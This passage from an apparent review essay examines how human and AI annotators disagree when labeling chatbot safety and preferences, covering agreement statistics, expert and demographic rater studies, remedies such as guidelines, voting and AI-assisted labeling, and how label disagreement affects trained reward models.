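Agreement was higher when people had a narrower question to answer. For *SalamahBench* (2026), a set of Arabic prompts, two annotators only had to confirm or reject a proposed harm category. They agreed on 94.2% of 291 prompts, with a kappa of 0.839. These figures imply that they rejected about a quarter of the proposals, so they weren't approving everything. But the sample included only prompts that both annotators had already judged harmful. Two annotators who would have chosen different categories on their own may also both accept the proposed one, just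 as two indexers may accept the same suggested term.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, though its judges are AI models. Six models answered the same yes-or-no questions about chatbot answers in English and in five translations. A consistent judge would give the same verdict in every language. The researchers corrected agreement for chance with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but can handle more than two sets of labels.

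The judges agreed more on whether the chatbot had refused violent and other plainly harmful prompts (average alpha 0.93) than on whether its answers were safe (0.66). Raw agreement was also higher for refusal (97% against 93%), so rare labels can't explain the difference. Judges can see a refusal in the text, but they have to consider an answer's consequences to decide whether it is safe.

The same study's comparison between types of harm is harder to interpret. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that AI judges are less reliable on advice in regulated fields, such as finance, than on violence. For the model Gemma, alpha for safety was 0.29 on advice and 0.75 on violence. Yet its raw agreement was higher on advice, at 98.8% against 95.5%. Gemma gave nearly all the advice the same verdict, so there was little evidence of whether it could distinguish safe advice from unsafe advice consistently.

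The same problem can occur in reverse when most samples are labeled harmful. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI in mental health counseling, compared an AI model's judgments of whether samples were harmful with those of two experts. The model agreed with the first expert 86.8% of the time and with the second 80.0%, but kappa was lower for the first (0.327) than for the second (0.387). The published rates imply that the first expert called 82 of 91 samples harmful. A judge who called every sample harmful would have matched that expert 90% of the time, more often than the model did.

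Some researchers report a third measure, Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to most labels falling in one category. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), some harm ratings had a high AC2 but a low alpha. A developer who saw only one of these figures could draw the wrong conclusion about the raters.

### Disputed items

Agreement can depend more on the choice of items than on the category. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for 225 prompts from a dataset of borderline cases that an AI filter had misclassified. When raters disagreed, they were usually one step apart on a four-point scale.

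*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 images that AI models had generated from users' prompts. The images came from a larger collection in which five raters trained in a written safety policy had already judged each image. Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to images on which those raters disagreed.

The published counts allow a rough calculation of how well the trained raters agreed before and after this selection. If "unsure" counts as "not unsafe," kappa is about 0.79 for the whole collection and about 0.29 for the chosen images. The rater pool and the policy were the same in both cases.

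DIVE also shows how agreement can hide a shared mistake and make a category look easier than it is. Rastogi and colleagues compared the trained raters' majority verdict with those of two automatic filters. All three agreed on 72% of the images chosen for bias, 55% of the sexually explicit ones and 43% of the violent ones. On the bias images, they mostly agreed that the content was safe, and jointly marked only 16 of 450 as unsafe. A demographically mixed group that judged the same images found harm in many of the bias images that the trained raters and filters had passed.

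The prediction about closed questions therefore holds up moderately well. The best support comes from questions about something visible in the text, such as a refusal, while the differences between broad categories of harm are partly due to scoring and sampling.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts would agree where mistakes could be fatal. They recruited three certified, US-trained psychiatrists with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience. One specialized in children and adolescents, one in adults and one in both. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practicing on examples. Each then independently rated the same 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD.

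The psychiatrists scored eight aspects of each answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The table gives their average scores and the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. Researchers commonly call an ICC below 0.40 poor.

| Aspect | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
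| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. Their scores for these answers differed from the group's average by about 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. The difference between those figures is small on a five-point scale, but the six most disputed answers all concerned suicide or self-harm.

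In interviews afterward, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether an answer would lead the person to seek help and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if the person then closed the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasized cultural context and wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

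Psychiatrist C's rule about disclaimers produced the sharpest disagreement. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4. A required only that an answer suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values, but their scoring guide may also have contributed. A score of 2 meant an answer had no disclaimer and "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans." A score of 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role and, where appropriate, a recommendation to see a professional. An answer that recommended a professional, had no disclaimer and did not overstep fit neither description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation.

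A developer could settle this by deciding whether a disclaimer is compulsory, and Psychiatrist A could then apply the rule even while disagreeing with it. Whether an answer contains a disclaimer is also a yes-or-no question that raters can check in the text, yet boundaries had the lowest reliability of all eight aspects. Being able to check a fact seems to improve reliability only if raters agree on what follows from it.

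In Jafari and colleagues' scoring guide, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, so C's high harm scores indicate that C saw the least danger. Jafari and colleagues interpret them as a sign that C saw the most. C was strict about disclaimers and empathy but lenient about harm, which doesn't fit the single cautious outlook that the paper describes.

The low reliability also has a statistical cause. Most answers scored near the safe end for harm, and C gave almost all of them the same score for boundaries. The ICC, like kappa, falls when items barely differ, even if the raters' scores are always close. But the lack of variation can't explain the gap of 1.69 points between A and C on boundaries.

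The experiment supports the negative half of the prediction about expertise, that a shared background is not enough to produce agreement. Like the four indexers in Quebec, the three psychiatrists had much in common but still disagreed. All three listed the same broad theoretical orientation and used cognitive behavioral therapy. Because only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, we can't tell whether their differences came from clinical philosophy or personal habit. The experiment also did not measure self-consistency, since no one rated an answer twice.

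Evidence that a shared framework raises agreement is less direct. The trained raters in Rastogi and colleagues' image collection worked under one policy and reached a kappa of about 0.79, but they judged much easier material. A proper test would have several psychiatrists with the same outlook and several with different outlooks rate the same answers.

### Who the rater is

Indexing researchers mostly compared people by training and experience, while safety researchers have also compared them by race, gender and age. For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters in the United States. Everyone rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers then removed 19 raters for careless work.

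The majority of raters disagreed with an in-house safety expert on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of all the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts wrote the rating guidelines for such work, so they may have recognized violations that others missed or applied a stricter standard.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analyzed these ratings along with others from the United States and India, covering 252 raters in all. A statistical model that included only the rater and the conversation explained 58.8% of the variation. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%.

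The small increase suggests that a developer who already knows how strict each rater is will learn little more from a demographic form. Demographic groups may still differ, because if one group is stricter on average, the first model already counts that strictness as part of each member's individual tendency. Without the individual effects, demographics and collection phase together explained 28% of the variation, but phase accounted for the largest differences.

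DIVE allows a more direct comparison. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 637 people in the United States and Britain, spread evenly across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each participant rated about 50 of the 1,000 images on how harmful they found them and how harmful others might find them.

The groups differed slightly. The probability that a woman would give a higher personal harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, the largest gap between ethnic groups, and 0.503 for the youngest age group compared with the oldest. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average personal harm score was 1.20 among Black raters and 0.77 among White raters.

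People agreed little better within their own group than they did overall, which suggests that these differences did not cause most of the disagreement. Reliability, after correction for chance, was 0.24 overall, 0.24 among men, 0.25 among women, and between 0.23 and 0.27 within ethnic groups. The clearest exception was Black raters aged 18 to 27, whose reliability was 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with everyone else.

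Most disagreement in DIVE was therefore between people of the same gender, age group or ethnicity. Part of it may come from individuals rating inconsistently, which the study was not designed to measure. Selecting disputed images also lowered all these figures.

Modest group differences can still change a verdict when a panel is small. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. The Black, Latino and South Asian groups each tended to flag 24 to 28 images that the other raters passed, or about 6% of the 450 images in the bias category. A developer with a mostly White panel would probably miss many of these images.

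### Inferring each annotator's rules

In 1962 Barbara Kyle sorted her two indexers' mismatches by cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) attempts something similar for safety labels, using a program that infers each annotator's working policy from the labels alone.

They started with BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and chatbot answers with safety labels. An AI model listed safety-relevant words and phrases from the dataset, which the researchers condensed into 483 concepts, such as ammunition. Software then marked which concepts each text contained. For each annotator, the researchers fitted a simple model that classifies a text as safe unless certain concepts, or combinations of them, appear. This lets researchers compare two annotators' rules line by line.

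Oesterling and colleagues first applied this to five AI annotators from the GPT-4o and Qwen families. Any two of them disagreed on 10% to 20% of BeaverTails samples, even when both came from the same family, so raw agreement was 80% to 90%. The dataset came without detailed guidelines for them to follow. These models are now old, so the rate may be different for current ones.

The researchers checked the inferred policies in three ways:

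- They predicted labels on new texts. On BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, the inferred rules matched the AI annotators' labels 71% to 83% of the time. For one Qwen model, they caught only 47% of the texts it had labeled unsafe.
- They created two artificial annotators by telling GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one case and drugs as safe in the other. The inferred rules correctly showed which topic each one ignored.
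- They edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that the rules blamed. In most cases, the annotator's new verdict matched the one the rules predicted.

They then compared each human DICES rater's rules with rules inferred from the experts' labels. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the chatbot had responded safely. The instructions were to judge only the chatbot's last reply, so Oesterling and colleagues classify this as a misapplied rule. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't say whether such replies were acceptable, so the researchers classify these cases as unclear rules.

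To look for differences in values, the researchers inferred rules from each demographic group's majority labels. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

The program finds the rule, but the researchers decide which cause to assign it to, and the same behavior could often be assigned to a different one. A rater who flags a conversation because of what the user said may have misread the instructions, or may think that a friendly reply to a racist remark condones it. The researchers attribute the objection to changing the subject once to an unclear rule and once to a difference between generations.

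The three tests show that the method can detect what an annotator reacts to, at least when the annotator is an AI model. They don't test whether it can distinguish a mistake from a conviction. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals what annotators disagree about but not why. With only 350 conversations, some of the rules that separate demographic groups may rest on one or two cases.

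A developer could test the classification by reminding raters to judge only the last reply and having them relabel the same conversations. If the classification is right, raters who misread the task should change their labels, and raters who considered the reply itself harmful should keep theirs. Until someone runs this test, the method is better for finding disagreements worth investigating than for deciding what to do about them.

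### When the content can hurt the rater

Research on indexing offers little guidance when labelers belong to the group that the content could harm. An indexer who assigns terms to a report on aerated ponds has no personal stake in the result. Hjørland's example of the feminist library is the closest parallel, but it concerns what readers are looking for rather than how a document affects its indexer.

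Homan and colleagues give an example from DICES in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree," and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Among the Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. If those rates held more widely, a majority of three randomly chosen Black raters would call the conversation unsafe about 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for three White raters. The gap is probably larger than usual, because the groups had 23 and 25 members and the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration.

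Someone who feels threatened by such a reply is partly reporting an effect on herself. Another rater's different reaction doesn't make that report wrong, whereas a second reading of an article might expose an indexer's mistake. The two questions in DIVE separate raters' own reactions from their judgments about others to some extent. When Rastogi and colleagues asked how harmful others would find an image, rather than how harmful the raters found it themselves, the figure for Black raters compared with White raters fell from 0.57 to 0.53, and the figure for women compared with men fell from 0.55 to 0.52. The groups' estimates of harm to others were therefore closer together than their own reactions.

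The people at risk may also be missing from the panel. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients and caregivers could have different standards from psychiatrists. Even if the three psychiatrists had agreed, their agreement would not have shown whether a suicidal person found an answer helpful.

Group membership doesn't determine a rater's label either, since about three in ten Black raters did not call the lynching conversation unsafe. A developer who recruits one person from each group can't tell whether many members share that person's reaction. To find out, the developer needs several raters from each group and has to keep their labels separate.

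## Trials of remedies in preference and safety labeling

A developer who wants labelers to agree more can give them stricter rules, take a vote among several of them, have them discuss their differences, or let an AI model help. The developer can also keep the disagreement and train on it. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly in single studies that measured agreement more carefully than improvement in the labels.

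### Detailed rules

The clearest test of written rules concerns hate speech, which is close to safety labeling. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. Everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group made the same judgment with only a short definition.

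| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People who had only the definition agreed no more than people who gave their personal views, and the two groups disagreed about largely the same posts. Asking labelers to set their own opinions aside therefore didn't improve agreement until they also had rules to follow. Going by the figures, the less common label made up about a fifth of the labels in every group, so its rarity can't explain the gap in kappa.

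The effect is in the same direction as in the indexing trials, where lists that prescribed a term raised consistency in 1963 but definitions tested later had little effect. However, Röttger and colleagues measured only agreement. Guidelines that defined hate speech differently might have produced equally high agreement on different labels.

Even detailed rules also fail to cover every case. Röttger and colleagues note that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines by 2021, and that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers had a scoring guide, but many answers fit none of its descriptions.

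To find gaps in labeling guidelines, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), a paper on annotation methods, proposes that labelers record which guideline they applied to each item, which they normally don't do. A developer could then sort disagreements much as Barbara Kyle did with her two indexers. If two labelers cite the same rule but give different labels, the rule is probably unclear. If they cite different rules, the policy needs to specify which takes priority.

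Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gave labelers a separate guideline for every comparison. AI models drafted each guideline and a list of qualities the user would probably want in an answer, and labelers could correct both. People who checked a sample of 500 rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average. This method addresses the vagueness of "better" because labelers no longer have to guess what the user wanted. But an AI model makes the first guess instead, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss minority preferences.

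### From rules to explained principles

Two leading developers have moved away from detailed rules in the guidance they publish for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values and removed much of the detailed style guidance because it said more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

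These documents guide models, and either company may give its labelers a much more detailed manual. The hate speech experiment suggests that labelers would agree less if they worked from the principles alone, because a value such as "care" requires at least as much interpretation as a short definition of hate speech. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't include a group that received reasons instead of rules.

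Reasons might help in cases that no rule anticipated. Explaining whether missing a document is worse than retrieving an irrelevant one, and why, could have settled more disagreements among the four indexers in Quebec than another rule about the number of terms. A developer could test this by repeating the experiment with a fourth group that gets principles and the reasons for them, and including posts that the detailed guidelines don't cover.

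Some loss of agreement may also be worth accepting, because labelers who understand a rule's purpose may notice where it doesn't fit.

### More labelers and a vote

Indexing offers little evidence on majority voting, because databases normally assign one indexer to each document. AI developers more often collect several labels for each comparison and train on the majority's choice. The nearest equivalent in indexing is the reviser who checked the work of new MEDLINE indexers.

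The argument for this rests on a short calculation. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each labeler finds it with probability a, whichever answer it is. Suppose also that labelers make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If agreement is 73%, a typical rate for preference labels, then a is about 0.84. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

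accuracy of a majority of three = a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

A majority of three would be right about 93% of the time, and a majority of five about 97%. Even at 63% agreement, the lowest of the early rates, each labeler would be right about 75% of the time and a majority of three about 85%.

Voting doesn't help if the 73% arises because labelers all see the right answer in 46% of comparisons and guess in the rest. When they all guess, the majority is right only half the time, so it is right in 73% of comparisons overall, however many labelers the developer hires.

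The calculation also fails when labelers want different things. Suppose 84% of them always prefer the shorter answer, 16% always prefer the more detailed one, and nobody makes a mistake. Two randomly chosen labelers still agree 73% of the time, and the formula for a panel of three still gives 93%, but this is now the chance that the panel sides with the larger group. Voting removes most of the smaller group's preferences: detailed answers win 16% of the time with one labeler, 7% with three and 3% with five. If the chatbot's users are evenly divided, adding labelers makes the training data less representative of them.

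Repeating the comparisons with the same labelers, as Hurwitz did with indexers, would separate mistakes from differences in values. Labelers who differ only in their values would repeat their own choices every time, while labelers who make independent mistakes 16% of the time would repeat them only 73% of the time, no more often than they would agree with a colleague. If labelers fall between these extremes, as indexers did, voting will remove both some mistakes and some legitimate preferences.

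### Help from AI models

Indexers became more consistent when a program suggested terms, but consistency can also increase when people accept the same bad suggestions. Liu and colleagues' results raise the same concern about preference labels.

The researchers first had labelers produce reference labels. The labelers could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final judgment themselves. The researchers then relabeled the same comparisons using several methods and counted how often the new labels matched the reference labels. They separated objective comparisons, such as those that depend on facts or working code, from subjective ones.

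| Method | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI models with human guidance and similar labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

In the method with the highest agreement (93%), a search program finds up to eight similar comparisons that people have already labeled, and an AI model receives them before it labels the new one. Liu and colleagues describe this as AI labeling guided by people, so the 93% isn't simply the score of people who had an assistant.

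For objective comparisons, AI models with human guidance did 6 points better than unaided people, and the labeled examples added another 6. For subjective comparisons, the corresponding gains were 1 point and 7 points. Nearly all the improvement on subjective items therefore came from showing the AI model how the same group of labelers had decided similar cases. This is consistent with the model learning the group's habits, as a new indexer might by looking up how colleagues had indexed similar articles.

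The reference labels also favored methods that used AI. The people who made the labels had guidelines drafted by AI models, and AI models had already checked many of the objective answers. Unaided people may have scored lower partly because they lacked tools the original labelers had. The original labelers also discarded comparisons they couldn't decide, which removed some of the hardest cases.

On objective comparisons, higher agreement probably means fewer mistakes, because the protocol required labelers to look up facts and have code run, which can catch bugs that an unaided person could easily miss. Reward models trained on labels made with the full protocol also did better on benchmarks than those trained on unaided labels. On subjective comparisons, nothing outside the group's own opinions shows that 84% agreement is better than 76%.

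A developer could separate accuracy from conformity by giving labelers deliberately wrong AI suggestions on some items and counting how many they accept. For subjective items, labelers could choose before seeing the suggestion and again afterward. If they often switch to the AI's choice but rarely give a new reason, the extra agreement probably isn't worth much.

Shared weaknesses in AI models make such checks more important. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) compared 11 models from five families with human labelers, using pairs of answers to 576 safety prompts. It concluded that AI judges of safety are not robust to artifacts, features of an answer that shouldn't affect the verdict. Those models are now old, but if every labeler consults the same model, whichever it is, its mistakes can spread through all their labels, just as the automatic indexer MTIX repeatedly indexed figurative apples as fruit.

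### Discussion, confidence and research proposals

Labelers can also discuss their disagreements. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this while building a benchmark of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. They recruited 10 safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four of the researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

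Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so giving in to a discussion partner would not by itself raise agreement. Agreement was 53% before discussion, barely above chance, and 49% afterward. In the 2020 study of summaries, by contrast, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other, perhaps partly out of deference.

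Discussion appeared to help more when the researchers were strongly confident in their judgments. Agreement among these judgments was 59% before discussion (76 comparisons) and 68% after it (65 comparisons), but with so few comparisons, chance could easily explain the difference. Selecting confident judgments may have raised agreement as much as discussion did. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the proposals' scores raised agreement further, to 83%, but left only about 19 comparisons.

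The recorded discussions help explain why talking didn't do more. Baig and colleagues used AI models to sort the causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
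| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question behind it | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A colleague can quickly point out a misreading or a missing reference. When people disagree about what to expect from a technique, they may need an experiment to settle it. Disagreements about how much weight to give each consideration resemble the differences in priorities that divided the indexers in Quebec.

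For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had been strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

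Instructions helped some AI judges. Giving models the rubric the human researchers used raised Fable 5's score from 46% to 60%, but Kimi K3's only from 58% to 59%. The rubric told judges not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often did. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it did worse than chance on the other 18. With so few pairs, each model's overall score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

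The gap between 60% and 77% measures how well models predict certain researchers' opinions, not how well they judge research. If the researchers' errors were independent, then by the voting calculation a judge who was always right would match these labels only about 87% of the time. *TasteVal* (2026) instead scores research judgment against experimental results, and on that measure the best model beats the expert baseline. The two results are compatible because a model could predict experimental results well without sharing experts' views about which experiments are worth running.

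### Keeping the disagreement

Xu and colleagues want developers to preserve differences between labelers instead of merging them into one label. They attribute fewer than a quarter of disputed comparisons to annotation error alone, citing Zhang and colleagues' analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They attribute much of the rest to differences in values, which they think are worth preserving whether or not this improves a model.

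They first ask developers to recruit labelers the way survey researchers recruit respondents, by deciding whom the data should represent and setting quotas for each group. A majority label from a narrow pool is weak evidence of how people outside it would vote, however many people voted. They also want developers to publish each labeler's choices.

A developer who has individual labels can train a model to predict how opinions divide, for example that 60% of people would prefer the first answer. Röttger and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A model can learn from the share of labelers who chose each option, predict each labeler separately, or use jury learning, which predicts how a panel with a chosen mix of people would judge an item. Similarly, Zunde and Dexter weighted each index term according to how many indexers had chosen it.

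The case for a single standard is strongest when a developer has a policy to enforce. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a social media company that must moderate content according to its own rules. Disagreement then means that a labeler misapplied a guideline or that the guideline is inadequate, and the company can correct either. Outsiders can also read the rule and object to it, which they can't do with an unwritten standard.

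Recording many views is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's beliefs takes dozens or even hundreds of labelers per item. One study they cite collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. When labelers give their personal views, it is also hard to tell a mistake from a sincere opinion. In early experiments by Liu and colleagues, reward models trained on opposing preferences tended to learn irrelevant features such as formatting, a finding they consider under-studied.

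Xu and colleagues accept that some decisions must have a single outcome and compare them to court rulings. When judges disagree, the majority's decision is binding, but the court also publishes the dissent, which later judges can use. A developer could likewise train on the majority's labels and keep the minority's labels and reasons.

Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general. They want developers to choose according to how they will use the data. This fits Hjørland's view that indexers should be consistent when they serve the same purpose. Storing each person's label is sensible either way, because a developer can merge labels later but can't recover individual labels from a majority vote.

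### Training on 1,095 people's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested what happens when a developer keeps raters' disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five of the 1,761 answers, so each answer had about three raters. They scored every answer on a five-point scale for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness.

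The researchers used the ratings to train seven small and medium-sized models, mainly with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers. The table shows how much toxicity fell under five ways of handling disagreement, compared with the untrained models.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
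|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average of the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasize that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

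The amount of data may explain part of this. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 toxicity ratings, while voting gives at most one label for each of the 1,761 answers. Requiring full agreement leaves only about 15% of the answers, or roughly 260. Unless the researchers equalized the training sets, the poor result for full agreement could mostly reflect a shortage of examples.

Averaging is the more informative comparison because, like voting, it produces one label per answer. It did nearly as well as keeping every rating, and clearly better than voting. But an average doesn't preserve minority views. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3. The advantage over voting may therefore come from recording how toxic people found an answer overall, not from keeping their different perspectives.

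A related test supports this reading. When Ali and colleagues kept every rating but reduced the scale from five points to three, the improvement fell from 0.242 to 0.225. It fell to 0.198 when they used two options and left out neutral ratings, although this also meant less data. Merging grades made the results worse here, as dropping role indicators did in technical databases.

The choice of raters mattered less than the method of combining their ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 0.046. Raters within each group still disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups, so recruiting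 from only one would not have produced a consistent standard.

All these scores depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates toxicity and emotional awareness. Its judgments matched human experts' 85% of the time, but it applies one standard to models trained on different people's values. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, and they may have been satisfied with answers that GPT-4o-mini scores low. A lower score for a model trained on their ratings therefore doesn't establish that it serves them worse. Having people from each group rate the trained models' answers would test whether it does.

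## What disagreement does to a trained reward model

Judges of search results can disagree about which documents are relevant and still rank search systems in nearly the same order. That is reassuring for a developer who only wants to know which of two chatbots is better. But in training, the developer turns preference labels into scores for individual answers, then changes the chatbot until its answers score highly, so errors in the scores can affect what the chatbot learns to write.

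### From labels to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores, a and b. Turning the formula around gives the gap that matches a given share P of labels in favor of A:

a − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

The reward gap between answers A and B is 0.41 if 60% of labels favor A and 2.94 if 95% do. A developer rarely has enough labels to measure the split on a single pair of answers, so the reward model estimates it from many similar comparisons.

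### Random mistakes

Suppose 95% of people prefer A to B, but labelers record the wrong answer 16.1% of the time, regardless of which one they prefer. That error rate alone would produce the 73% agreement typical of preference labels. A would then win 0.95 × 0.839 + 0.05 × 0.161, or about 80.5% of the labels, and the reward gap between A and B would fall from 2.94 to 1.42. For a 60/40 preference, it would fall from 0.41 to 0.27. A still gets the higher reward in both cases.

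In general, if labelers flip a share f of their labels at random:

observed share − 0.5 = (1 − 2f) × (true share − 0.5)

The better answer therefore still comes out ahead unless labelers are wrong more than half the time. But with 16.1% of labels flipped, the developer needs about 2.2 times as many to detect a close preference with the same confidence.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved more generally, in *Distributional Preference Learning*, that a reward model with enough data will rank answers by their average value if errors in how people value them follow the same distribution for every answer. In practice, the distribution probably differs between answers. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that people label consistently when an answer breaks an explicit instruction, but less consistently when they have to choose between a practical answer and an empathetic one.

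### Two groups that look like one weak preference

A 60/40 split can also arise without any mistakes. Everyone may slightly prefer A and pick it 60% of the time, or 60% of people may always want A and 40% always want B. The reward model learns a gap of 0.41 either way, and a chatbot trained only to maximize the score will always give A. This does little harm if everyone has the same weak preference, but if there are two groups, 40% of people never get the answer they want.

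Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves the majority a small inconvenience but may leave poorer students unaware of how they could afford college.

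More comparisons can't solve this, because they don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. In another of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, answer A is worth 0 to everyone. Answer B is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, so it is better on average. If B were worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, it would be worse on average. The labels split 50/50 in both cases, so no method that uses only these labels can tell which answer is better on average.

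In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe a model trained on pooled labels from people who disagree as serving a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. They measured the ratio of the best average benefit any model could give real users to the average benefit the trained model gives them. In the worst case, this ratio grows at least in proportion to how sharply people's choices follow their preferences. It can grow exponentially if the developer keeps the trained model close to the one it started from, which is standard practice. These results are for the least favorable populations, so actual losses may be much smaller.

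### When three answers compete

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that uses the average share of comparisons each answer wins. With three or more answers, the model can therefore give its highest score to an answer even when most annotators prefer a particular other answer to it.

Their proof includes an example with three options, which we can apply to the patient with an acoustic neuroma. Suppose 60% of people value a survey of treatments at 10 and the rest value it at 0. A list of questions for the doctor is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the others. Everyone values general reassurance at 2.

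| Answer | Average value | Wins against survey | Wins against questions | Wins against reassurance | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of treatments | 6.0 | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| List of questions | 2.8 | 40% | | 90% | 65% |
| Reassurance | 2.0 | 40% | 10% | | 25% |

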